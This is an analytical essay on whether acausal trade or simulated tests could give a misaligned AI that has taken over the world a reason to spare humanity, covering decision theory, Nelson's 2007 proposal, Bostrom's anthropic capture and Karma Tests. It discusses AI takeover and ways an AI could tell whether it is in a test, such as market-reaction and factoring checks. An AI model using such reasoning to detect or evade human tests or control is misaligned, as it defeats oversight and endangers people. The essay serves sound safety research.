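# Acausal trade as a lasting reason for an AI to spare humanity

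## How trade without contact could give an AI a reason to spare humans

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents that cannot communicate with or affect each other. Each does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same in return. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Some AI safety writers have used it to argue that an AI that had taken over the world might still leave humans alive, because agents it can never meet would reward it for doing so. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the suggestion to a message Rolf Nelson posted on an online discussion board in 2007.

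The AI in question is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what its makers intended, and it is powerful enough to seize control. A standard example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI has nothing against humans, but it has other uses for the matter and energy they live on. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that an AI with effectively all power and no motive to keep humans alive would end up killing them, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. Sparing them would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so a very weak motive might be enough. The AI might care about humans slightly for their own sake, or somebody else might compensate it for keeping them alive. If it does not care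 about them at all, humans survive only if their survival serves the AI's other goals.

Some reasons of that kind are practical. In their open letter *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2023) argue that humans may turn out to have a use nobody has thought of yet, and that an apparent chance to kill them safely may be a trap. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, suggests that humans could be useful as workers, or in simulations that help the AI find out why no aliens have appeared. But one reader of the open letter replied in the AI's voice, "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long". An AI that keeps learning will extract the information it needs, build better workers and check for traps.

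### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

A less obvious reason to spare humans is that an agent the AI can never contact might reward it for doing so. The case for this starts with the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version in which an agent plays against her perfect psychological twin. The two are in separate rooms, each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does, and each cares only about her own winnings.

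| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best. Nothing she does affects her twin's choice, so she holds it fixed and compares the two entries in each column. Defecting earns her $1,000 more in both columns, so she defects. Her twin defects for the same reason, and each gets $1,000.

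Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. Learning that she had cooperated would be worth $1,000,000, because she would learn that her twin had too. Learning that she had defected would be worth only $1,000, so she cooperates.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai (2009) first set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, also leads to cooperation in the twin game. A UDT agent starts from a prior, the probabilities it holds before considering any evidence or calculation. It uses that prior to choose the best policy, a rule matching an act to each thing it might observe, and sticks to the policy after the evidence comes in. Both twins run the same rule, so the agent need only compare the two outcomes in which they act alike. Dai treats the decision as the output of a program, and logically equivalent programs must give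 the same output for the same input, wherever they run. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose own theory also favours cooperation, compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure of what the other shows, although neither affects the other.

The twin need not be an exact copy. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) works through a case in which an agent who cooperates expects the other player to do the same with probability 0.8. At the payoffs above, cooperating is then worth $800,000 on average. If the choices match equally often when the agent defects, defecting is worth 0.8 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $1,001,000, or $201,000. Because defecting gains an agent only $1,000 and the other player's cooperation is worth $1,000,000, even a weak correlation between the two decisions is enough to favor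 cooperating, as long as the choices match more than 50.05% of the time.

EDT and UDT come apart once news of the other side arrives. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, a paper about cooperation between civilisations too far apart to meet, imagines a similar game with twenty players who reply by post. A postal worker with a nearly flawless record tells one of them that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so by EDT she should defect, and the same would hold if she had heard that everyone else was cooperating. All the players hear such forecasts and reason in this way, which is why most of them defect. A UDT player would keep to a policy of cooperating whatever the postal worker reports, because that policy looked best beforehand. (The same trait makes her pay in counterfactual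 mugging, a puzzle about a bet on a coin that has already landed the wrong way.)

Philosophers have not settled which decision theory is correct. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both boxes. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers agreed with CDT and 20% favored taking only the closed box. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. We therefore can't assume that a powerful AI would reason the way acausal trade requires.

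### From copies to trading partners

A paperclip-making AI and an agent that cares about humans have different goals. LessWrong's *acausal trade*, a reference article on the forum where much of this theory took shape, extends the idea to such agents. Its toy example has two programs, one that values time and one that values space. Either might run in a world rich in the resource it has little use for. If each then serves the other's goal, both do better on average than if each always pursued its own.

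A misaligned AI on Earth could make the same exchange with a powerful agent that is out of reach and wants humans to survive. The agent might be too far away for light to travel between them, or in another of the branches into which history splits under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. It considers what kinds of AI might have taken over planets like Earth and predicts how each would treat its humans. For the kinds that would spare them, it uses some of its own resources to make paperclips. The AI on Earth never sees those paperclips, but it reasons that such an agent may exist and would correctly predict whether it spares humans, and that there are therefore more paperclips in the world as a whole if it spares them.

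According to LessWrong, the AI could not gain from the trade if it killed the humans anyway, because a partner good enough to take part would foresee that decision, even a switch at the last moment, and would give it nothing in return.

A bargain of this kind has three requirements, and Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, presses on all of them:

- **A partner who values humans.** Someone has to want these particular humans alive enough to spend resources on it. Soares asks why distant agents would choose humans over everything else they could buy, such as giant gold obelisks.
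- **A payment the AI values.** Goodwill is worth nothing to a paperclip maximiser. The partner must pay in paperclips, or in whatever the AI happens to want, and the AI must care about paperclips it will never see.
- **A partner whose act depends on a correct prediction of the AI's act.** Soares imagines a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock "cooperates" whatever the other player does, so the other player does best to defect. A partner that would make the paperclips anyway gives the AI no reason to spare anyone.

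A short inequality brings these together. Let *c* be what it costs the AI to keep humans alive, and *V* the worth of the payment by the AI's own lights. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the partner pays if the AI spares humans, and *p*₀ the probability that it pays if the AI does not. The trade gives the AI a reason to spare humans when

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *c*.

Suppose sparing humans takes a billionth of the AI's resources, and the partner's return is worth a millionth of them. Sparing humans is then worthwhile if the probability of getting the return is more than one in a thousand higher when the AI spares them than when it doesn't. For an AI that follows causal decision theory and is sure of its own place in the world, the difference is zero, because its act has no effect on the partner. An AI that follows evidential decision theory conditions each probability on its act and updates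 both as evidence arrives. One that follows updateless decision theory compares whole policies using its prior probabilities.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

How long the reason lasts depends on what the AI is unsure of. Empirical uncertainty is ignorance of a fact that observation could settle. For example, an AI unsure whether a planet around a nearby star has life would be able to find out with a good enough telescope or a probe.

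Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that logic or mathematics fixes in advance, such as whether the trillion-trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. Enough calculation would give the answer, but observing the world would not help. Someone who has not calculated the digit may reasonably put the chance that it is odd at one half. Writers in this field call such a fact a logical coin because it can replace a coin toss. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the general problem as how to assign "something like probabilities" to statements that an agent has neither proved nor disproved. One solution, logical induction, gives each statement a price, as if it were a stock, and revises the prices day by day as a slow process of deduction proves more theorems.

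Self-locating uncertainty is not knowing which of several possible observers one is. An AI might know that there are one original and a thousand simulated copies with the same memories, and still not know whether it is the original. Nelson's 2007 proposal relied on this. As Turchin describes it, humans who succeeded in building a friendly AI would have it simulate hostile ones and switch off any that destroyed humanity, so that a real hostile AI could not rule out being in such a test. This uncertainty can influence even an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT), because if it is in a simulation, its behaviour causally affects what the simulators do next.

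An AI considering a distant trade faces both empirical and logical uncertainty. Whether a suitable partner exists is largely an empirical question, though an AI that cannot see that far would have to judge it from indirect evidence, such as evidence about how often life arises. What a given partner would do is closer to a logical question, because the partner's program and inputs determine its output as surely as mathematics determines a digit of pi. The same is true of the AI's own decision. Dai writes that an agent "can't be certain about the consequences of a choice", because it does not know all the logical facts that connect its output to the behaviour of other programs.

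### What it means for a reason to survive learning

A reason to spare humans survives learning if it still favours sparing them after the AI has learned all it can, whatever it learns. For trade, this means that the gap between *p*₁ and *p*₀, multiplied by the value of what the AI would receive in return, must still exceed the value of what it would give up by sparing them.

An AI could lose this reason to spare humans because of what it observes. The EDT player lost her reason to cooperate when she got the postal worker's forecast, because she then had good evidence of what the others would do, and her own choice added nothing to it. An AI might likewise find strong evidence that partners who care about humans are extremely rare. Practical reasons to spare humans usually end this way too, as the AI learns what humans are useful for.

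The AI could also lose this reason through calculation, without any new evidence. It might think for longer and prove that agents of the relevant type never reward it, or that they reward it regardless of what it does. Either result makes the two probabilities equal. An AI that bases its choice on its current beliefs would then no longer have the reason, just as a bet on a digit of pi no longer appeals to someone who has computed the digit and found that they lost.

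This leads to the claim that a reason based on logical uncertainty does not expire. The weaker version is only about observation. The AI cannot observe what a program outputs in places beyond its reach, so it could survey everything within reach and still have the same reason to keep humans alive. The stronger version is that calculation would not remove the reason either. The AI may never be able to finish the calculation, because a partner as intelligent as itself is too hard to predict fully. Or it may follow UDT and keep acting on its prior even after it has the answer.

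## Simulated tests, from 2007: could an AI learn that its world is real?

Nelson posted his proposal in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology. It requires only an AI that cannot rule out being in a test, and does not depend on logical uncertainty or an unusual decision theory.

### Nelson's promise

Nelson described two possible futures. In one, people build a friendly AI in 2040 and all is well. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to work out some calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. It is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware to do so. People in 2007 can't make the good future more likely, but Nelson suggested that they could make a loud and credible promise about what they will do in it. Around 2050, they will ask the friendly AI to build a copy of the rogue AI, with the beliefs, goals and observations that the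 original would have had, and run it until it is about to decide whether to destroy humanity. If the copy goes ahead, they will shut it down before it finishes C. If it relents, becomes friendly and does the calculation in some harmless way, they will let it finish.

The rogue AI of 2040 has read the internet, so it knows about the promise. It also knows that everything would look the same to it if the year were 2050 and it were the copy. This self-locating uncertainty gives it a reason to hold back. The choice of goal also matters. The AI wants only calculations, and those done inside a simulation still count, so the simulators can reward it with what it wants.

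Let *q* be the probability the AI assigns to being in a test, and *s* its chance of completing C if it leaves humans alone. If it destroys them, it completes C for certain in the real world and never in a test, so its chance is 1 − *q*. Sparing them is better when *s* > 1 − *q*, or equivalently *q* > 1 − *s*. In a draft analysis later in 2007, Nelson gave cooperation a value of 0.999 and an unopposed takeover a value of 1. With those values, sparing humans is better whenever *q* is above one in a thousand.

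The right value of *q* depends on how many tests people run. Suppose they run *N* tests in any friendly future, and let *F* and *R* be the chances of a friendly and a rogue future. If the AI thinks it is equally likely to be any of the AIs that share its observations, the odds that it is in a test are *N* × *F* to *R*. With a thousand tests and equally likely futures, the odds are 1,000 to 1. With the same number of tests and a friendly future only a hundredth as likely as a rogue one, they are 10 to 1. One critic objected that rogue AIs could want endlessly many different things and that nobody could simulate them all. The reply was that a random sample would be enough, provided it resembles the range of AIs that might really arise. A rare kind of AI would then be equally rare in the tests and in reality, so the odds would stay the same.

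The assumption that the AI should treat all these positions as equally likely has some support in philosophy. In 2004 Adam Elga imagined a villain, Dr. Evil, who learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should take seriously the possibility that he is the duplicate and surrender, but he was "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion. Nelson, who came across Elga's paper later, doubted that Elga would surrender in Dr. Evil's place.

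Nelson also worked through an example with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that considers the computer programs able to produce its observations and gives shorter ones more weight. A coin toss decides whether Alice builds a friendly AI or Bob builds AIXI by mistake, and Alice has announced that her AI would build a simulated AIXI with the same inputs. AIXI then has two programs that explain what it sees, with the same physics and the same history up to the coin toss. They differ mainly in whether they identify the observer as the first powerful AI ever to exist or the second. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so the program that identifies it as the second could be up to about ten bits longer and AIXI would still cooperate.

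People would not have to work out the best promise in advance, because they could promise to ask the friendly AI, once they had it, which promise would have worked best, and to act as if they had made that one. Nelson wanted humanity to give up no more than about a hundred-thousandth of its future resources.

Nelson acknowledged several ways this could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations. Its goal might refer explicitly to things outside any simulation. Its makers, who take their own world to be real, might build in an axiom that the AI's world is real too. (*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes roughly the reverse. Developers would give their AIs "Simulation Theology", a worldview built on the simulation hypothesis, and run experiments to see whether it makes them less deceptive.) Another critic thought that a rogue AI would make itself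 unable to understand such threats before it first looked at the outside world. But the copy would do the same and fail its test, so this helps the AI only if *q* is below the threshold anyway. Nelson thought the chance of success was small, but worth taking given what was at stake.

### Anthropic capture

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) named the idea "anthropic capture" and left out the promise. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists it among ways of limiting what an AI can do, along with sealing the AI off from the world and installing tripwires that shut it down. Bostrom argues that mature civilisations could run vast numbers of simulations, and that a young AI using a small part of one planet's resources would take far less computation to simulate than one that has spread across galaxies. If even a modest share of those civilisations chose to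 run such simulations, a young AI should give substantial probability to being in one.

How the AI responds depends on its goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation. Killing humans would gain it 10²⁴ extra paperclips if its world is real, while simulators could offer it at most 10¹⁵ for sparing them. The expected gain from killing is 0.001 × 10²⁴, or 10²¹ paperclips, about a million times the expected gain from sparing them. Such an AI would behave much as if it were certain that its world was real. Bostrom contrasts it with an AI that wants only forty-five virtual paperclips. Simulators could easily satisfy that AI, so nearly all its expected gain depends on pleasing them, and it might not take over the world even if it could.

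Anthropic capture therefore works best on AIs with modest goals. To influence a paperclip maximiser, the simulators would have to offer it paperclips outside the simulation, as in the scheme Matolcsi proposed in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*.

Running more simulated tests would not persuade an AI that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) to spare humanity if the reward is too small. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* considers people who hope that an AI will hand over half of the reachable universe. They plan to use their half to run so many copies of the AI that it will think it is almost certainly a copy, and to give the copies 1% of the universe for being nice. A paperclip maximiser that compares whole policies would find that taking everything yields one universe's worth of paperclips, with no copies ever run, while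 handing over half yields 0.51, however many copies are run. Soares also expects such an AI to ignore threats to make its copies suffer, because agents that give in to threats attract more of them.

### Buying influence with cookies

Later in 2014, Bostrom proposed a bargain that does not require the AI to doubt that its world is real. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom 2014) describes a fallback, named after the desperate long pass in American football, in case nobody can work out how to give an AI human values. The designers would instead give the AI a goal that makes it want to follow the lead of other AIs elsewhere in the multiverse, hoping that some of those AIs care about something close to what humans care about.

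The mechanism is a "porous" value, one that covers an enormous volume of space but is easy to satisfy in any one place. For example, the AI might want every region of space about the size of our observable universe to contain at least one "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte data file. It can make a cookie in its own region but not in the others. AIs in those regions can make one with almost no resources, and in return our AI lets them influence what it does. Some of them may use that influence to get it to look after the humans near it, whom they know nothing about and so could not help directly.

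Bostrom gives a formula for mixing this value with another. Leaving out a very small term, it is

*U* = *U*₁ × (1 + *γU*₂).

Here *U*₁ is the AI's main goal, which might be paperclips if its makers fail, *U*₂ is the share of independently created alien AIs that make the cookie, and *γ* is the weight on cookies. With *γ* at 0.1, persuading 1% of alien AIs to make the cookie raises *U* by 0.1%, so an AI with 10¹¹ galaxies should be willing to give up about 10⁸ of them. Bostrom's figure is 10⁹, ten times what the formula gives. If the alien AIs capture 1% of this surplus, 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and those values carry 1% of the weight in their decisions, humans would get about a hundred galaxies rather than Bostrom's thousand. That is still a lot for such a weak motive.

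The cookie needs a recipe that other superintelligences can guess but civilisations at a human level cannot, because those civilisations might make cookies without being able to offer anything useful in return. If *U*₂ counted every AI that made a cookie, an alien AI could gain influence by creating thousands of copies of itself, so it counts only AIs that arose independently. And if alien AIs were going to make the cookie anyway, to trade with somebody else, our AI would have no reason to offer anything for it. Bostrom therefore suggests counting only cookies made specifically for this trade.

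Proof that the world is real would not affect this bargain, but learning more about how distant AIs behave could. The bargain's weakness is that someone has to build in the porous value beforehand. Bostrom says an ordinary paperclip maximiser may not find acausal trade profitable. It might care only about paperclips it has made itself, and it might discount the possibility that it is in a simulation.

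### How an AI could tell

Nelson's deterrent lasts only as long as the doubt behind it. Bostrom's book suggests that an AI might never be able to get rid of that doubt. Soares imagines someone who hopes to achieve this by training a young AI in more and more complex games, so that it is never sure whether it has reached reality yet. Soares thinks it would know, and offers several ways it could find out:

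- **Computing power.** The real world contains vastly more of it than any simulation that humans could run.
- **Its own origins.** The real world would be the first with a convincing account of how the AI came to exist, and the first in which the hardware it runs on is continuous with everything around it.
- **Markets.** The AI could make some superhumanly good trades and watch how the world's stock markets react. Faking the reaction may be very hard without running a lot of human minds. If markets turn out to be easy to fake, Soares expects that something else will not be.
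- **Problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.** Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very long number can take an enormous amount of computing, but anyone can check the answer with a single multiplication. If the AI's computers produce the factors, there must be a lot of computing power somewhere.

The AI cannot tell whether the factors came from its own computers or from the simulators' much larger ones. The market test has the same limitation, since a civilisation with enough resources could run the human minds. These tests set a minimum for how powerful the simulators must be, which rules out anything humans could build today but not a civilisation with the resources of many galaxies.

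Matolcsi replies to Soares that humanity's distant descendants could run far more convincing simulations than we can. They would only have to fool a young AI that is just clever enough to take over the world and has not yet had time to build vastly larger successors. If computer simulations weren't good enough, these descendants could set aside real planets, let life evolve there until it built an AI, and watch through tiny robots. That AI would find no flaw in the physics, because the physics would be real.

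Some physicists think they can rule out simulations because they would take too many resources. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* discusses a 2025 paper in which the astrophysicist Franco Vazza calculates that a universe like ours could not simulate another like it. An AI could repeat the calculation and conclude that nobody in a universe like its own is simulating everything it sees. But the article argues that Vazza does not address the basic premise of Bostrom's hypothesis. Bostrom's original argument was about simulating minds and what they perceive, and a simulated test could leave out anything the AI never examines.

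Time is a bigger problem for the deterrent. Suppose an AI starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is in a test, and simulators run only one test in a thousand long enough for the AI to settle its whole galaxy. Once it has done so, it should put the odds at 1 to 1. If only one test in a million runs that long, the odds fall to 1 to 1,000, about where Nelson's AI would stop cooperating. Matolcsi accepts that the AI will grow steadily surer that it is not in a simulation, because simulators would be unlikely to run such a large one. The AI's doubt that its world is real is strong when it first has to decide what to do with humans and much weaker a million years later, so Matolcsi's scheme requires the AI to bind itself before it investigates.

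### Simulators who tamper

One of Nelson's critics argued that a rapidly improving AI might detect small discrepancies that no human would notice, or work out that its universe does not allow detailed simulations with any plausible amount of resources. The reply was that an AI that has only ever lived in a simulation does not know how much detail to expect, and that the simulators could also manipulate its working memory to remove any realisation that its world was fake. The critic thought this possible but demanding, because the simulators would have to do more than run the laws of physics. They would also have to find and edit the right thoughts in a mind that might be rewriting its own memory system.

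Faking what the AI observes may be easier. *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) responds to a newspaper essay about experiments that might reveal that our world is a simulation. It points out that anyone able to create a universe would know the experiments were coming, and could fix any flaw in time or make the equipment report the wrong data. An AI that runs such a test and finds nothing wrong therefore learns little, because a competent simulator would have ensured that result.

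Another commenter on Nelson's idea dismissed this sort of reasoning, comparing it to a computer program that prints "THE GENIE DID IT!" whatever anyone types in. On this view, the all-powerful deceiver becomes less plausible with every detail it has to explain. That is right if simulators who can fake a lot of detail are rarer than simulators who can fake a little, as they probably are. But some simulators might be able to fake anything. Their worlds would look exactly like the real one, so no observation could change the odds between the two. In the long run, the AI would be left with its initial probability of being in such a simulation, and nobody knows what that probability should be.

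Turchin adds that if simulations can contain simulations, an AI in a test cannot know how many levels are above it. An AI that got out of one test could find itself in another.

Even if an AI could never be sure its world was real, that doubt might not give it a reason to spare humans. Soares argues that simulators might just as well reward an AI for pursuing its own goals effectively, or for filling the universe with molecular corkscrews, as for being nice to humans. If the AI has no idea which behaviour they would reward, the possible rewards cancel out and it may as well ignore them. Matolcsi replies that the AI would have to consider who would want to simulate this particular moment on Earth. Earth's descendants are an obvious answer, and those who are friendly to humans have at least as much reason to do it as those who are not. This guess seems reasonable for a world that closely resembles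 the simulators' own history, but much less so for simulators in general.

### Tests with falsified mathematics

The AI could also lose its doubt by calculation. Nelson's odds depend on *F*, the chance of a friendly future. An AI that understood well enough how civilisations develop might work out that ones like ours almost never build a friendly AI. *F* would then be close to zero, and hardly anybody would exist to run the tests.

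*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a forum post from April 2025, proposes a way round this, in which the simulators falsify mathematics and logic as well as physics. They cannot make 2 + 2 equal 5, but they can edit the simulated minds to never think about certain parts of mathematics and to believe invented parts instead. They can also edit what those minds observe, so that predictions from the false mathematics always seem to come true. They would mainly falsify what the post calls "Kingmaker Logic", the part of mathematics and logic that determines which kinds of agent end up ruling the universe. This would include how hard it is to align a superintelligent AI.

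In a test, the simulators make an agent believe that it rules its universe and that rivals are logically impossible. For example, the subject could be a cabal of old ladies who have mastered wizardry and believe that magic has been mathematically proven to exist. The subject then chooses how to treat the weak. If it is kind, the simulators bring it out of the simulation and give it resources in the real world. If it is cruel, it gets fewer resources but no harsh punishment, since the simulators might be in a test themselves. Whenever the subject finds a contradiction, the simulators rewind its thinking and edit it so that the discovery never happens.

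An AI that had really taken over Earth would be unsure where it was, and therefore unsure about logic too, because its proof that humans always lose might be part of a test. Under the proposal, it would give up only about one billionth of the universe. The post's defender puts the number of stars within reach at 10²², so this would leave ten trillion of them for humans and other weak agents. If the reward for kindness were worth as much to the AI as everything it already had, a net probability of just over one in a billion would be enough to justify giving up that share. The post suggests that the reward could be vastly larger, up to "a googolplex times more paperclips", but this would not sway an AI whose goal has an upper limit.

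Another claimed advantage of the proposal concerns UDT agents. To win over a UDT paperclip maximiser with ordinary simulations, people have to give it more paperclips elsewhere than it gives up here. This leaves fewer happy humans overall, so anyone who cares only about the total should refuse. A trade across different logical possibilities could benefit both sides. The AI gains if alignment turns out to be easy and humans gain if it turns out to be hard, so each side has less risk of ending up with nothing. This advantage looks real, but it comes from reducing that risk, not from deceiving the AI. An AI that kept to the policy that looked best before it did the calculation could accept such a deal without anyone tampering with its mathematics.

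Commenters questioned most of the other steps. One argued that a powerful civilisation that had solved alignment would have no reason to run these tests, and that humans running them to fool a superintelligence is little evidence of how common they are. The post's defender answered that the argument needs only a remote possibility, and that anyone in a conflict who feared total defeat would have a motive to run them. The same commenter doubted that we could ever trick every part of a superintelligence's cognition. The reply was that the subjects could have human-level intelligence or lower, and that a friendly superintelligence could run the tests in the far future.

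The first part of that answer creates a new problem. If most subjects are no cleverer than humans, a superintelligence has good evidence that it is not a test subject. To think otherwise, it would have to believe that a far greater mind had built a false mathematics that could fool a superintelligence, and could catch every contradiction the AI found. Nobody has to deceive the AI that really takes over Earth in this way, because that AI is not in a test. But it has a reason to spare humans only to the extent that it thinks such deceptions work on minds like its own.

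Matolcsi, who joined the discussion, was more worried about what the simulators would want. An AI that doubts logic itself can't assume that they care about humans, or about "agents" at all. They might be crystal people who want it to preserve rocks. The defender replied that the AI could be kind to every weaker agent, since there is plenty of room. Matolcsi answered that there is enough room only if "agent" and "existing" keep their ordinary meanings. Simple rules like "be kind to existing agents" might also count for less in a world where probability works differently. The AI also can't assume that few simulators enjoy torture just because evolution rarely produces such beings, since beings from another logic may not have evolved. Matolcsi thought this sort of trade was worth trying eventually, but saw "a decent chance that it basically won't work at all".

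The post's defender says that nobody can prove or disprove that they are in a Karma Test. If so, no amount of calculation will remove an AI's doubt. But an AI that distrusts its mathematics must also distrust the argument for sparing humans, which uses the same mathematics to weigh a tiny probability against a huge reward. The defender admits not knowing what probability a superintelligence would assign to such a test, and can only hope it would be high enough.

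## Choosing a policy before the facts are known, from 2009

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent keeps to the policy that looked best from its prior. An AI that follows UDT therefore already disregards part of what it knows when it decides how to act, so nobody has to falsify its mathematics. The claim that trade could protect humans however much an AI learns depends largely on this feature.

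### Paying for a bet that is already lost

The standard test case comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that never lies and can predict what anyone would do, tells a player that it has just tossed a fair coin. On heads, it would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks for the $100. Nothing else depends on her answer, and she will never meet Omega again.

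Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs her $100 and brings in nothing. If she had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party should she refuse, which would have made paying the cheaper option. But she hears about the game only once the coin has landed.

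| | Would sign the contract before the toss | Pays after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Yes | No |
| **EDT** | Yes | No |
| **UDT** | Has no need to | Yes |

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) refuses to pay because paying would only lose her money. One that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) also refuses, because although paying would be good evidence that she would have won $10,000 on heads, she already knows the coin landed tails. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives the same verdicts. UDT pays. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) explains that her decision affects both the heads world and the tails world, which have equal weight, and that learning which one she is in does not change the weights.

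One of Nesov's commenters defended paying by imagining that Omega instead told her it would have given her $10,000, but had simulated her on tails and she refused to pay. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays, and the only way to be that sort of person is to pay when the time comes. Another commenter imagined a friend who spends $100 on your behalf on one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery, picks the wrong one, and asks for the money back. Most people would probably feel that they owed it. But the friend actually spent $100, and paying helps maintain the friendship, so this intuition doesn't carry over neatly to Omega.

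Nesov also rules out an easy answer to the problem. Under the many-worlds interpretation, the coin might land heads in another branch, where another version of the player collects the $10,000. He therefore stipulates that it lands tails in nearly all branches. This matters for an AI deciding whether to spare humans. If the partner who rewards it lives in another real branch, the AI's paperclips are real too, and it need not care about anything imaginary. The mugging covers the harder case, in which the world where the AI would have been rewarded does not exist.

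### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Later that year, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaced the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to a player who would have paid the $100 for an even digit. For someone who has not worked out the digit, the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as with the coin.

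As with any logical coin, she could find the result by calculation but not by observing the world. An AI with enough computing power could calculate it in a moment, even if it were shut in a box.

The bargains that concern humanity involve facts much less clear-cut than a digit of pi. The difficulty of aligning a powerful AI may be partly a logical fact, since it depends on what certain learning algorithms do when run. In the insurance bargain that people debated in 2024, that difficulty takes the place of the coin flip.

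### How calculation settles the odds

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. In standard logic any statement implies a true one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. So a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it.

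Logical induction, which treats probabilities as stock prices, relaxes this rule. In *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. While a deductive process produces theorems, traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. Each trader follows a strategy computable in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a finite amount.

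Suppose a reasoner kept pricing "this digit of pi is odd" at 30 cents for distant digits, while about half of them turned out to be odd. A trader who bought every share would make an average of 20 cents on each, and could do so indefinitely. A logical inductor can't allow such unlimited profit, so if no efficient strategy can predict the digits, its prices must approach 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues give a figure of about 10% for "the digit is a 7". Once the deductive process has shown that a particular digit is even, the price of "odd" for that digit falls towards zero.

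The proof that such a reasoner can exist is also an algorithm for building one. For any trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades because they match its own valuations. The algorithm merges the traders into one "supertrader", adds more traders each day, and sets prices at which the supertrader makes no trades. The prices can reflect patterns long before those patterns are proved. If a program only ever produces outputs in a certain range, the reasoner learns this without running the program to the end each time. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

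The guarantees hold only in the long run, and *Logical Induction* calls its own algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It gives no useful deadline for a given price to settle. The price of a statement that the axioms can neither prove nor refute never settles at 0 or 1. This exception does not cover the decision of a trading partner whose program finishes running, because the output of such a program is provable. An AI might still lack the computing power to reach that proof in the lifetime of the universe, and its doubt would then last for practical purposes. But it is unsafe to assume that doubt about any particular question will last. An Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, the paper's first example of an uncertain conjecture, on 20 November 2026. It was one of dozens of open problems that djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying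 the mathocalypse*, reports AI solving or helping to solve within a few months.

Logical uncertainty therefore ends, and an AI that acts on its current beliefs then loses its reason to honor the trade. An AI that still honors it does so because it chose its policy using an earlier prior and has kept to that policy.

### Why an agent might keep paying

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) argues that a consistent agent may have to treat logical probabilities updatelessly. Suppose an AI must write a program that will later face a version of the mugging decided by the millionth digit of pi. The AI cannot yet calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. Whatever the program wins or loses goes to the AI.

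The AI only has to decide whether the program pays when Omega asks. Choosing "pay" means accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that thinks the two equally likely will take that bet, so it will write a program that pays even when the program can prove the digit is even. To a program with that proof, Omega is in effect demanding $100 because 2 + 2 = 4. If the AI wants to behave as it would have designed its successor to behave, it needs a "logical prior" that it never revises, and it must keep caring about worlds it knows are impossible. The post calls this conclusion "pretty startling" and asks whether it can be avoided.

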